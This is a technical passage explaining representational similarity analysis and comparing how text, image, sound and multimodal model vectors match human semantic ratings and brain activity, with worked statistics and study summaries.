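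The diagonal of each table holds the distance from each word to itself, which is always zero. These zeros match in any two tables, even unrelated ones, so they have to be left out of the correlation. Including the four zeros with the six social distances in the example would change the correlation from −0.31 to 0.70. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) uses a simulation to show that this mistake can produce convincing correlations between unrelated sets of data. With 535 words, the effect would be much smaller because the diagonal would make up less than half a per cent of the distances.

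### Testing for chance

The standard significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, but word pairs that share a word are not independent. Changing the vision rating of "dog" changes all 534 distances that involve "dog". If the 142,845 pairs were independent, a correlation of only 0.01 would be significant at p < 0.001.

The usual solution is to shuffle words rather than pairs. A program keeps the text distances fixed, shuffles the sets of ratings among the words, and recomputes the correlation, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the fraction of arrangements, including the original, that give a correlation at least as high as the original's. Because each word's ratings stay together, shuffling preserves the dependence between pairs.

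Four words have only 24 arrangements, so we can check them all. For vision, two arrangements give a correlation of 0.66 or more. One is the real arrangement, and the other, which swaps the ratings of "dog" and "love" and those of "car" and "idea", gives 0.71. The p-value is 2/24, or 0.08, which is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Four words are far too few for this test in any case, and Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items.

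That swap gives "love" and "idea" the high vision ratings, and the match still improves. Distances show how far apart two words are on a scale, but not which is higher. This is mostly harmless for word vectors, because a number that falls as things become more visible carries the same information as one that rises.

Shuffling can show that the vectors and a property are related, but it cannot test whether the vectors match vision better than social life, because it assumes that there is no relation. For that question, Nili and colleagues suggest a bootstrap when there are too few participants to compare results across people. The program draws a new set of words from the original ones, allowing repeats, and computes both correlations. It does this many times to measure how much the difference between them varies. Nili and colleagues warn that the basic version is slightly optimistic. A low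 p-value also does not rule out other explanations, such as a general difference between concrete and abstract words that correlates with the vision ratings.

### Why the correlations are small

In RSA, a correlation of 0.2, which would be weak between two ordinary scales, can come from vectors that contain a good deal of information about a property. There are two mathematical reasons for this, and both are easiest to show for squared distances. Cosine distance can be treated as a squared distance because, for vectors of length 1, it is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance.

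Suppose that one number in the vectors correlates at r with the vision ratings, and that the two are jointly normally distributed (they follow a bell curve together) and have the same spread. Take two words at random. Let U be the difference between their ratings and V the difference between their vector numbers. U and V also correlate at r, so

V = rU + √(1 − r²) W

where W is independent of U and has the same spread. Squaring both sides gives

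V² = r²U² + 2r√(1 − r²) UW + (1 − r²)W²

Only the r²U² term in V² rises and falls with U². W² is independent of U because W is. UW is equally likely to be positive or negative, however large U is. Since U² and V² have the same spread, the correlation between them is r².

A correlation of 0.7 between the scales therefore becomes 0.49 between the squared distances, and 0.3 becomes 0.09. Borcard and Legendre (2012), in *Is the Mantel correlogram powerful enough to be useful in ecological analysis?*, credit the result to Dutilleul and colleagues and stress that the proof covers only normally distributed data. Most words have taste ratings near zero, so these ratings are far from normal and r² is only a rough guide for them.

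Thornton found the same pattern in simulations in *Effect sizes from representational similarity analysis are too small*. It also appeared with unsquared distances, with Spearman correlation and with several dimensions at once, though the results tended to fall slightly below r². When two normally distributed scales correlate at 0.7, the exact correlation between their unsquared distances is 0.45. Thornton gives the example of Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.49 between distance tables from human and monkey visual cortex. The dimensions behind those tables might correlate at 0.70. Thornton suggests taking the square root as one possible correction, but only for researchers interested in the underlying dimensions rather than the distances.

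The other reason is that the distance between two word vectors depends on everything the vectors encode, while each comparison uses one property. Suppose that vectors encode k independent properties perfectly and give them equal weight. Squared distances along separate dimensions add up, by Pythagoras' theorem, so the squared distance D between two words is

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k

where d₁ is the squared distance for one property, such as vision. Let each term have variance s². The other terms are unrelated to d₁, so the covariance of D with d₁ is simply s². The variance of D is ks². The correlation is therefore

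s² / (s · s√k) = 1/√k

With 14 properties, the expected RSA correlation for each property is 1/√14, or 0.27, even if a regression could recover every rating from the vectors without error. If the vectors encoded each property imperfectly, with r = 0.7, the expected correlation would be r²/√14, or 0.13.

Real properties overlap, so they can score above 0.27. A property's score also depends on its weight in the vectors. If we doubled every number that encodes vision in the same perfect vectors, the squared vision distances would become four times as large. The correlation for vision would rise from 0.27 to 4/√(16 + 13), or 0.74, and the correlation for every other property would fall to 0.19, even though the vectors would contain the same information as before. RSA thus measures how strongly a property affects the distances between vectors, not how much information the vectors contain about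 it.

Noise in the ratings lowers the scores further. Nili and colleagues estimate this effect by correlating each participant's table with the average of the others', which gives a lower bound on the score the true model could reach (the "noise ceiling"). Researchers cannot do this directly with the Binder norms, because each session covered one word and no rater supplied a full table. They could instead split each word's raters in half, build a table from each half, and correlate the two tables.

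### Partial correlation

Properties that overlap, as vision and social life do for words that refer to people, can borrow each other's scores. Partial correlation tries to remove this. If T, V and S are the distances from text, vision and social life, the correlation between text and vision after controlling for social life is

r(T, V | S) = [r(T, V) − r(T, S) · r(V, S)] / √{[1 − r(T, S)²] · [1 − r(V, S)²]}

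Suppose that text correlates at 0.30 with vision and at 0.40 with social life, and that vision and social life correlate at 0.60. Controlling for social life cuts the vision correlation from 0.30 to 0.08, while controlling for vision cuts the social correlation only from 0.40 to 0.29. Most of the text's apparent match with vision would be due to what vision shares with social life.

Partial correlation also solves the 1/√k problem, but only when the encoding is nearly perfect. If vectors encode 14 independent properties perfectly, controlling for the other 13 removes everything from D except vision, and the correlation rises from 0.27 to 1. If each property is encoded with r = 0.7, controlling for the other 13 sets of ratings removes only part of what those properties contribute to the distances. The rest remains as noise, and the correlation rises only from 0.13 to 0.15.

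The method also removes whatever two properties share, even when the shared part belongs to both. A funeral is sad partly because it is unpleasant, so controlling for either rating removes much of the other. The more properties a researcher controls for, the less of each one remains to test. Noisy ratings have the opposite effect, because they leave some of a property's influence in the score.

Raufaste and Rousset (2001), in *ARE PARTIAL MANTEL TESTS ADEQUATE?*, give an example in which the p-value from a partial Mantel test does not reflect the real risk of a false positive. A small partial correlation with a low p-value is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

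### Reweighting the dimensions

Instead of adjusting the correlation, a researcher can adjust the vectors. Ordinary Euclidean distance counts all 300 numbers equally, including those that have nothing to do with vision. A reweighted distance gives each number its own weight. If x_i1 is the first number in the vector for word i, the squared distance between words i and j becomes

D_w(i, j) = w₁(x_i1 − x_j1)² + … + w₃₀₀(x_i,300 − x_j,300)²

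The program finds the non-negative weights that make these distances match the vision distances as closely as possible. If the vectors were perfect and kept each property in its own numbers, the program would set every weight outside vision to zero, and the correlation would rise from 0.27 to 1.

In *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023) used people's judgements of how similar words are to choose which numbers in the word vectors to keep and which to drop. They did this separately for eight domains, such as sports and professions. Keeping only 20 to 40 per cent of the numbers strongly improved predictions of the similarity judgements, and the numbers kept differed between domains. They then used each set to predict the 65 Binder attributes. The numbers kept for professions best predicted cognitive,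 emotional and social attributes, and those kept for fruit or vegetables best predicted taste.

Reweighting gives up the main advantage of RSA, that it needs no training. The researcher has to test the fitted weights on held-out words, not just held-out pairs. If "dog–car" is in the training set and "dog–love" is in the test set, "dog" has already been used to fit the weights. Setting aside 107 of the 535 words leaves 91,378 pairs for training and 5,671 for testing. The other 45,796 pairs, nearly a third of the total, combine a training word with a test word and go unused.

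Weights on single numbers also depend on the arbitrary orientation of the vector space. If vision lies along a direction halfway between two axes, no pair of weights on those axes can isolate it. Allowing weights on every combination of two numbers would fix this, but 300 numbers would need 45,150 weights. Training a regression from the vectors to the ratings is simpler. It needs only 300 weights and an intercept for each attribute, and it can also show which words score high.

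## Do text, image and sound vectors match different properties?

Vectors made from text, pictures and sound recordings match different human ratings, though they also overlap a good deal. The differences roughly follow what each source records. For example, a photograph of a lemon shows its colour, which a recipe leaves out, but not what people use it for. It is less clear whether adding pictures to a language model brings its vectors closer to human ratings or to brain activity.

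### Predicting features from text and from pictures

Collell and Moens (2016), in *Is an Image Worth More than a Thousand Words?*, compared text and image vectors on McRae and colleagues' feature lists. They used the 400 nouns with enough pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took the text vectors from GloVe and made the image vectors by running up to 500 pictures of each thing through AlexNet, an image-recognition network.

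They kept the 43 features that applied to at least 25 of the nouns. For each feature, they trained a linear classifier to separate nouns that have it from nouns that don't, and tested it on held-out nouns. They scored the classifiers with F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the nouns that have the feature and wrongly labels few others as having it.

Image vectors were generally better at predicting colour, motion, and form and surface. Text vectors were better at predicting what things are for and "encyclopaedic" facts, such as whether something is dangerous. This pattern was expected, but there were exceptions. Text vectors did better on "has a handle", which is a visible feature, and image vectors did better on "lays eggs", which a photograph rarely shows.

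Collell and Moens suggest that image vectors do well when the things that share a feature look alike. Canaries, eagles and penguins resemble one another, so image vectors were better at picking out birds. Text vectors were better at picking out weapons, which include objects as different in appearance as rocks, bows, rifles and axes. Handles also vary in appearance. A round door handle looks nothing like the handle of a bag. A good score for image vectors therefore does not mean that the feature is visible in the pictures.

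The two kinds of vector also had much in common. Both predicted category membership, such as being a bird, better than they predicted most other features, and both did badly on touch. The results were similar when Collell and Moens tried a newer image network, skip-gram vectors and several other classifiers. But the 43 features included only one each for touch, taste and sound, so the experiment provides little evidence about senses other than sight.

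### Three kinds of vector against the Binder norms

The Binder norms cover those other senses, along with space, time and social life. Wang and colleagues compared them with vectors from three sources.

| Vectors | Source | Numbers per word | Rated words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Skip-gram on about 800 million words of Wikipedia | 300 | 530 |
| Image | VGG-19, an image-recognition network, on 50 to 100 ImageNet pictures per word | 4,096 | 202 |
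| Sound | Up to 50 recordings per word from Freesound, a website for sharing sounds | 300 | 436 |

To make the sound vectors, a program cut each recording into short slices and described the mix of frequencies in each slice. It then sorted the slices into a fixed set of types, counted how often each type occurred and averaged the counts over all the recordings for a word. This method discards the order of the sounds. It is also much cruder than the image network, which had learned from labelled photographs to detect the visual patterns that distinguish kinds of things.

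Sound vectors exist for 436 of the rated words, but only 413 of the rated words are concrete, so at least 23 abstract words must have sound vectors. It is unclear what a recording of an abstract word would contain, and the word's vector may reflect little more than how people label their uploads.

Wang and colleagues used RSA to compare each kind of vector with each of the 14 properties. They show the results as bar charts without the numbers, so readers can tell the direction of each result but not its size.

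Text vectors matched abstract properties, such as social life and cognition, better than image or sound vectors did. Image vectors mainly matched vision, motor action and spatial properties. Sound vectors mainly matched vision and audition.

This pattern could have come from differences in word coverage, since only text vectors were available for nearly all the words. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 188 words that had all three vectors, most of them concrete nouns, and found the same trends. So text vectors matched social life and cognition better than image or sound vectors did, even for words that mostly name physical things. But because so few of the 188 words were abstract, the repeat is a weak test of how well image or sound vectors match the abstract properties in general.

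Comparing the three sources on one property is safer than comparing several properties for one source, because tied distances affect some properties, such as taste, more than others. Comparing text with images on vision alone avoids this problem because it uses the same ratings for both.

Some of the matches look odd, because photographs do not show how a hammer feels in the hand and recordings do not show what a dog looks like. This may be because the properties vary together. A hammer and a mountain differ in shape, in whether people handle them and in whether people use them to find their way. Image vectors that separate tools from landscapes will therefore match the motor and spatial ratings as well as the visual ones. Similarly, animals, vehicles and musical instruments differ in both sound and appearance. Wang and colleagues did not use partial correlations to separate the properties,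 so their results can't show how much of each match is due to the property itself.

### Adding pictures to text vectors

If text and image vectors match different properties, combining them might give a better match overall. Wang and colleagues tested two ways to combine them, Ridge and MMskip. They left out sound because it made the combined vectors much worse.

Ridge starts with the words that have both a text vector x and an image vector v. It finds a table of weights W that brings Wx as close as possible to v for these words, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. It then uses W to predict an image vector for every word in the vocabulary, including words without pictures. It scales the text vector and the predicted image vector to length 1 and joins them into a list of 600 numbers.

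Because both halves have length 1, the cosine distance between two joined vectors is the average of the distances in the two halves:

D_joined = ½ (D_text + D_predicted)

The predicted half is a linear function of the text vector and contains no picture of the word, so D_predicted is a text distance with different weights. This makes Ridge close to the reweighting described in the previous section, except that the program fits the weights to pictures instead of ratings.

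Suppose text vectors have two numbers, one related to food and one to bright colour. "Lemon" is (0.8, 0.6) and "canary" is (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosine distance is 1. If W halves the food number and doubles the colour number, the predicted image vectors are (0.4, 1.2) and (−0.3, 1.6), which are only 0.13 apart. The distance between the joined text and image vectors is 0.56. The two words have moved closer because of their colour, but the colour information was already in the text vectors. The pictures only increased its weight, and they need not have shown lemons or canaries.

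Collell and Moens (2018), in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, measured how much such predictions resemble real image vectors. They trained a linear mapping from GloVe vectors to image vectors, using a set of 9,251 words, and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each held-out word. The predicted vectors were more like the text vectors they came from than the real image vectors, sharing 38 per cent of their neighbours with the text vectors and 24 per cent with the image vectors. Using a small neural network instead narrowed the gap to 35 against 27 per cent.

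In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Ridge vectors matched the sensory and motor properties better than text vectors did, and the abstract properties worse. The largest gains were for taste and smell, which is surprising for a method that uses photographs. Wang and colleagues report that the predicted image vectors captured these two properties well but do not say why. A likely reason is that pictures of food tend to look alike. Weights fitted to pictures should therefore bring food words together, and these are the main words with high ratings for taste and smell.

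Ridge keeps all the abstract information in the text, because the original text vector makes up half of the joined vector. The correlations for abstract properties can fall simply because sensory differences now have more weight in the distances. Wang and colleagues conclude that the pictures conflict with the abstract information, which may be true of the distances.

MMskip uses the pictures earlier, while the program is still learning the text vectors. It trains skip-gram as usual but adds a second goal for words that have pictures, which is to make each word's vector fit its own image vector better than randomly drawn ones. The resulting vectors were only slightly better than ordinary text vectors. Wang and colleagues explain that words with image vectors make up just 5 per cent of the text, so the second goal rarely applies.

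Neither method is a good test of what pictures could add, because Ridge uses pictures only to set weights on the text vectors and MMskip hardly uses them. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues mapped phrases such as "old man" onto the Binder ratings and found that adding an adjective changed a noun's profile in similar ways for text and image vectors.

### Newer image networks

Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, repeated this kind of comparison with much stronger models. They trained a separate linear regression to predict each Binder attribute, using the 155 rated words for which they had good pictures, all names of objects. They also trained classifiers to predict 278 McRae features for 1,854 objects. The table gives average results for some of their models. For the ratings, it shows the typical error on the scale from 0 to 6, so lower is better. For the features,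 it shows the F1 score (in per cent) minus what guessing would achieve, so higher is better.

| Model | Learned from | Error on Binder ratings | Score on McRae features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Text | 0.89 | 39.1 |
| Gemma | Text | 0.67 | 49.8 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 0.80 | 44.5 |
| Swin-V2 | Pictures | 0.74 | 47.0 |
| SigLIP (image side) | Pictures with captions | 0.71 | 50.1 |
| Untrained image network | Nothing | 1.43 | 15.4 |

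Swin-V2 learned from pictures without captions or category names, but did better than GloVe on both tests. The best text model, Gemma, scored slightly higher than every image model on the Binder ratings and almost as high as the best image model on the features. The gap between old and new text models was larger than the gap between the best text and image models.

Text and image models also differed much less in which properties they captured than Collell and Moens had found. Image models generally did better than static text vectors on colour, as before, but they also did better on functional and encyclopaedic features. On the Binder ratings, the strong text and image models had similar results across the groups of attributes. However, image models still tended to be more like one another than like text models in terms of which attributes they predicted well.

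The feature data had changed too. Oneata and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to fill in the gaps in McRae's lists, which raised the number of things that "taste good" from 28 to 335. Some of the difference from the 2016 results may come from the new answers rather than the new networks.

An image model can also predict a taste without any information about taste, because nearly everything that tastes good or sweet is food, and food is easy to recognise in a picture. Oneata and colleagues measured how far each feature stayed within a single category, such as food or animals, and correlated this with how well each model predicted the feature. The correlation was between 0.41 and 0.59 for every trained model, but it was 0.34 even for the untrained network, so features concentrated in one category may simply be easier to predict. Still, much of the models' success at predicting taste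 or movement could come from information about categories.

The Binder results also need caution. Each regression had about 124 training words but at least 300 numbers per vector, enough to fit the training ratings exactly. The accuracy of such a regression on new words depends partly on vector length, which may have put the 300-number GloVe vectors at a disadvantage. The errors are also hard to compare between attributes. Angry was the easiest for most models, probably because few of the 155 objects have anything to do with anger, so a guess near zero is rarely far off.

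Image vectors are never a source of information entirely separate from language. Somebody has to decide which pictures count as pictures of a dog before a program can average them. AlexNet and VGG-19 also learned from photographs that people had sorted into named categories.

Even a network trained only on pictures, without names or captions, can pick up some language, because photographs contain signs, labels and packaging. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed words on background pictures and computed a vector for each word from the output of DINOv3, a network trained this way. In its two largest versions, words with related meanings had vectors that were close together. For 60 per cent of the country names tested, the capital was among the ten nearest of 1,560 other items. The researchers controlled for similar spelling.

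This does not undermine the earlier comparisons, because in DINOv2, the predecessor that Oneata and colleagues used, the capital was among the ten nearest neighbours for at most 2 per cent of the countries. But for the largest current image networks, a match with human ratings may come partly from text that the network has in effect learned from.

### Language models trained with pictures or sound

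Multimodal models learn from text together with pictures or sound, so researchers can compare word vectors from their language side with vectors from similar text-only models. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, made this comparison for 320 nouns, half naming objects and half naming events. They compared the models' vectors with 48 of the Binder attributes, taken together, and with brain scans of 36 people who had read the nouns one at a time.

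Bavaresco and Fernández mainly compared three models that all start from BERT and continue with contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs of items together and pushes other pairs apart. In SimCSE, each pair consists of two slightly different versions of the same sentence's vector. MCSE adds pairs of pictures and captions. CLAP uses pairs of sound recordings and captions. For reference, they also tested BERT, VisualBERT (a version of BERT with further training on pictures and text) and some other models.

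Each noun's vector was the average of its vectors from five neutral sentences, such as "Someone mentioned the submarine". The study then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) with Spearman correlations.

| Model | Learned from | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| SimCSE | Text | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| MCSE | Text and pictures | 0.45 | 0.19 |
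| GloVe | Text | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| CLIP | Text and pictures | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| VisualBERT | Text and pictures | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| CLAP | Text and sound | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The ratings correlated with brain activity at 0.27, more strongly than any model did. Training with pictures made the match worse in both direct comparisons: MCSE did worse than SimCSE, and VisualBERT did worse than BERT. It also added nothing new, since each picture-trained model's correlation with brain activity was zero once Bavaresco and Fernández controlled for the corresponding text-only model.

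They considered whether the neutral sentences had put these models, which had learned from captions, at a disadvantage. They tried caption-like sentences instead, such as "A woman is using a" followed by the name of a tool. Every model then matched the brain activity better, but the text-only models still matched it best.

A single correlation for all 48 attributes could hide the pattern that Wang and colleagues found with Ridge, in which sensory properties gained and abstract ones lost. The set includes attributes such as Pleasant and Time, and Bavaresco and Fernández note that a model may be unable to learn about these from pictures and sounds. Their result shows that training with pictures did not help overall, but it may still have helped with vision.

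*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* reports results for vision separately, using a simpler test. The researchers checked whether the vector for a sensory adjective such as "small" was closer to a synonym ("little") than to an antonym ("big"). Random guessing would be correct half the time.

| Model | Visual words | Other sensory words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.4% | 74.7% |
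| VisualBERT | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| CLIP | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (built on Mistral-7B) | 65.0% | 69.2% |

CLIP had the best score on visual words but did much worse than BERT on the rest. LLaVA shifted slightly in the same direction compared with Mistral, the text model it is built on. These results are consistent with a trade-off between properties, but VisualBERT did worse than BERT on both kinds of word. CLIP also differs from BERT in much besides its use of pictures, so the size of its lead on visual words is hard to interpret.

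CLAP's correlation of 0.03 with the ratings is weak evidence that sound is useless for learning word meaning. Its text encoder started as BERT, which scored 0.53, so the near-zero score reflects how further training changed the distances between words. Unlike MCSE, CLAP did not keep training on ordinary sentences alongside its captions. Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that this difference and the amount of training data may explain part of the result.

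CLAP's vectors for recordings do contain information about sound. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) trained regressions and other probes on vectors for recordings of speech, music and noise. The probes reliably recovered loudness, reverberation, pitch and the balance of high and low frequencies. The vectors for text descriptions of reverberation also aligned with the direction the probes had found for reverberation in the recordings. So CLAP's text vectors may encode some properties of sound, even though the distances between nouns hardly correlate with the Binder ratings as a whole. None of these studies tested the text vectors on the Audition ratings alone.

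### A conflicting result from brain scans

A later experiment from the same research group suggested the opposite. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, compared six models trained with pictures and four text-only models with brain scans of 16 people. The participants had seen 180 words, each in six different sentences and next to six different pictures. The researchers gave the models the same material where possible, but text-only models received just the word when participants had seen it with a picture. The researchers analysed two sets of brain areas, one involved in language and one in vision.

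The conflict is clearest for BERT and VisualBERT, which were in both experiments. The table gives their correlations with brain activity.

| Words and brain areas | BERT | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 320 nouns shown alone, areas for word meaning (2025) | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 180 words in sentences, language areas (2026) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 180 words in sentences, visual areas (2026) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 180 words with pictures, language areas (2026) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
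| 180 words with pictures, visual areas (2026) | 0.08 | 0.48 |

The 2026 experiment did not use human ratings, so it contradicts only the finding about brain activity, not the finding that text-only models match the Binder attributes better.

The largest gaps are for words shown with pictures, partly because VisualBERT received the same pictures as the participants and BERT did not. When Bavaresco and colleagues removed the pictures from the models' input, the correlations for VisualBERT, CLIP, LLaVA and ALIGN (a model similar to CLIP) fell sharply. VisualBERT still did better than every text-only model, but ALIGN did worse than BERT. LXMERT, which also learns from pictures and text, did best in this test, and its score barely changed without the pictures.

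For words in sentences, the advantage was limited to a few models. VisualBERT and LXMERT did better than BERT in both sets of brain areas. The newer models LLaVA and IDEFICS2, which can hold conversations about pictures, did not do significantly better than the text models they are built on. So the choice of models matters, but it cannot explain why the order of BERT and VisualBERT reversed.

Bavaresco and colleagues think the explanation is what the participants saw. In the 2025 experiment, participants read nouns alone and judged how often they came across each thing, which may not have made them imagine it in much detail. In the 2026 experiment, they saw each word with a sentence or picture for context and were asked to think about its meaning. If this made them draw more on visual knowledge, there would be more visual information for models trained with pictures to match.

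This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why BERT did so badly. In the language areas, BERT's correlation for words in sentences was only 0.02, and even GloVe did better. GloVe may have had an unfair advantage, because the scientists who collected the scans used GloVe vectors to choose the words. But if BERT's vectors were a poor fit for these words, VisualBERT's lead over BERT is weak evidence that pictures help.

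Bavaresco and Fernández averaged the three layers that matched best, while the 2026 comparison used only the best layer for each model. In the language areas, VisualBERT's correlation for words in sentences was 0.10 in the first layer and zero in the last two, and BERT's varied between 0.02 and −0.08. Picking the best layer with the same data used for the final score makes every model look somewhat better than it is. It also favours the larger models, because they have 33 layers to choose from and BERT has only 13.

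The differences between models are probably less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. The 180 words form 16,110 pairs, and the 2026 paper gives p-values of about 0.01 for correlations of 0.02. Treating all the pairs as independent would give roughly the same p-values, but the pairs are not independent. Bavaresco and Fernández used the same kind of test to compare models, so their gap between 0.23 and 0.12 is also less certain than it looks. Their gap on the ratings, between 0.53 and 0.27, is much larger.

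A model can also match visual brain areas without having learned from pictures. Mistral, a text-only model, correlated at 0.07 with these areas when participants read sentences, close to the best score of 0.09. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports a similar finding for people looking at photographs. Language models' vectors for the photographs' captions predicted activity in areas that respond to places, bodies and faces, in most cases only slightly less accurately than vectors from image networks. These areas seem to respond largely to what a picture shows, and a caption can convey much of that.

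Captions may also affect the comparison between text-only and picture-trained models, because a model trained on captioned pictures also learns from the captions. Captions describe visible scenes in more concrete terms than most writing does. LXMERT learned language from scratch instead of starting from BERT, so its lead over BERT could come from its training text rather than the pictures. Bavaresco and Fernández suspect that captions can also harm a model by pulling its vectors towards more concrete meanings. Neither experiment included a model trained on the captions alone, which would separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures.

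## Which human ratings can be predicted from text vectors?

Text vectors alone predict most Binder ratings fairly well, including many ratings of how things look, sound and taste. Researchers show this by training a program to predict a word's ratings from its vector and testing it on words outside the training set. Most of the comparisons so far used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether words with distant vectors also have different ratings. A learned mapping like this one tests whether the vectors contain the information behind a rating, even if that information has little effect on the distances between vectors.

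### Leaving one word out

Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, writes the linear version of the mapping as

B = WM

Here W is the table of text vectors, with a row for each of the 535 words in the Binder norms and 300 columns. B is the table of ratings, with 535 rows and 65 columns. Each column of M holds the 300 weights of a linear regression for one attribute. No M fits all the ratings exactly, so the program computes one that keeps the squared errors small.

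Utsumi also tried a small neural network. It computes 150 weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1, and then computes the 65 ratings as weighted sums of those values. This mapping lets the network capture nonlinear relationships, such as a rating that rises steeply and then levels off.

In both cases, Utsumi predicted each word's ratings with a mapping fitted on the other 534 words. This gives a full table of predictions, which researchers can compare with B by column or by row. Comparing columns gives a correlation for each attribute, which shows, for example, whether words with higher predictions for Loud were also rated louder by people. Comparing rows gives a correlation for each word, which shows whether the attributes with higher predictions for "dog" also received higher ratings.

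The row-by-row figure overstates how well the text vectors predict the ratings, as it did for the Mandarin ratings, because a mapping can score above zero by predicting roughly the average profile for every word. Predicting a higher rating for Vision than for Taste is right for most words, but it doesn't show which words name more visible things. When Chersoni and colleagues replaced the text vectors with random numbers, the average correlation was still 0.20 by word but close to zero by attribute.

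The regression also fitted chance patterns in the random numbers, so its predictions were worse than using the average profile alone. Its explained variance was −0.73, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than always guessing an attribute's average. The correlations below are by attribute unless stated otherwise.

### Categories and descriptions

In 2015, Dana Rubinstein and colleagues ran an earlier version of this test, using yes-or-no features instead of ratings. They trained programs to predict features of concrete nouns from four kinds of text vectors. They separated features that place a thing in a category, such as being an animal, from features that describe it, such as its size or colour. The average F1 score was 0.73 for category features but no more than 0.37 for descriptive ones.

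Later experiments with feature lists had similar results. In one by Sommerauer and Fokkens, described in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025), skip-gram vectors were generally good at predicting what things do and what people use them for, but poor at predicting perceptual features such as colour.

These results suggest that text vectors encode what kind of thing a word names but little about its appearance. However, some of the gap may come from omissions in the lists. If nobody mentioned that crows are black, a correct prediction that they are would count as an error.

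### Which properties are easiest to predict?

Utsumi trained skip-gram, GloVe and compressed PPMI vectors separately on Wikipedia and on COCA, a collection of contemporary American texts, and fitted both a linear mapping and a network to each set. The average correlation over the 65 attributes ranged from 0.43 to 0.63. Skip-gram did best throughout, and its highest score, 0.634, came from COCA and the network. COCA is less than a third of the size of the Wikipedia collection, but it gave better results in five of the six comparisons. COCA also had an advantage because "dog" and "dogs" were counted as the same word in its text.

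The order of the attributes by prediction accuracy was similar in all 12 sets of results. With the best vectors, the average correlation was above 0.7 for causal, cognition, social and attention attributes. Most of the sensory and motor attributes came next, and temporal, spatial and taste attributes came last. Despite the lower sensory averages, predictions for Vision, Pattern, Shape and Texture were as accurate as those for abstract attributes.

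Utsumi reports that many of the differences between properties are statistically significant. However, the sample for the significance test is the 12 sets of results, which all use the same words and ratings. The test therefore shows that the order of the properties would probably hold for similar vectors, but gives little evidence about whether it would hold for other words.

The most surprising result was that the vectors predicted emotion ratings relatively poorly, since programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative work well. Utsumi found that only the three weakest properties did significantly worse than emotion attributes, and suggested that people learn about emotions more from feeling them than from language.

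In 2020 Utsumi repeated the analysis with separate scores for concrete and abstract words. According to Carter and colleagues, predictions were worse for abstract words than for concrete ones on every type of attribute except emotion. So the vectors encoded emotion reasonably well for abstract words like "grief", though the overall average didn't show this. *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks* also reports high correlations between people's emotion ratings and predictions from newer language models. These results weaken the argument that text lacks information about emotion, but people may still learn about emotions mainly by feeling them.

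### The regression matters as much as the vectors

A low score can be due to the mapping from vectors to ratings and not the vectors themselves. Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Extrapolating Binder Style Word Embeddings to New Words*, trained five types of regression on the same GloVe vectors. They used 95 per cent of the words for training and the rest for testing, over 100 random splits. The table shows the average R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions explain.

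| Regression | How it predicts a rating | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear | Weighted sum of the 300 numbers | 0.03 |
| Ridge | The same, with a penalty on large weights | 0.29 |
| Random forest | Average of many decision trees | 0.41 |
| Nearest neighbours | Average rating of the words with the closest vectors | 0.51 |
| Neural network | Several layers of weighted sums | 0.61 |

The low score in the first row probably reflects a shortage of training words rather than a lack of information about the ratings in GloVe vectors. About 508 words are too few to fit 300 weights. If the vectors are roughly normally distributed, the fitted formula's squared errors on new words are about 508/(508 − 301), or 2.5, times as large as those of the best possible linear formula. If the best formula left 40 per cent of the variation unexplained, the fitted one would leave about 98 per cent unexplained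 and score 0.02.

Chersoni and colleagues avoided this problem with partial least squares. This method finds the direction in the vector space along which the words' positions vary most strongly with their ratings, then repeats the search on the variation that remains. It predicts the ratings from the words' positions along these directions, called components. The researchers used 30 components, so each prediction depended on 30 numbers instead of 300.

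The researchers compared ten kinds of vectors. The table shows some of them, including two versions of skip-gram. One uses the two words on either side as context, and the other uses words that are grammatically linked, such as "eat" and its object. The last two columns are from a different test, which compared each word's predicted profile with the 534 real ones. They show how often the correct word was the closest match or among the ten closest.

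| Vectors | Correlation by attribute | Correlation by word | Correct word first | Correct word in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.69 | 0.76 | 18% | 58% |
| Skip-gram (nearby words) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 19% | 64% |
| Skip-gram (grammatical links) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 23% | 74% |
| ELMo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 22% | 68% |
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.82 | 30% | 76% |
| Random numbers | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0% | 1% |

The right word ranked first 30 per cent of the time, which is impressive because guessing would succeed about once in 534 attempts. A predicted profile has to be accurate enough to distinguish a word from others of the same kind.

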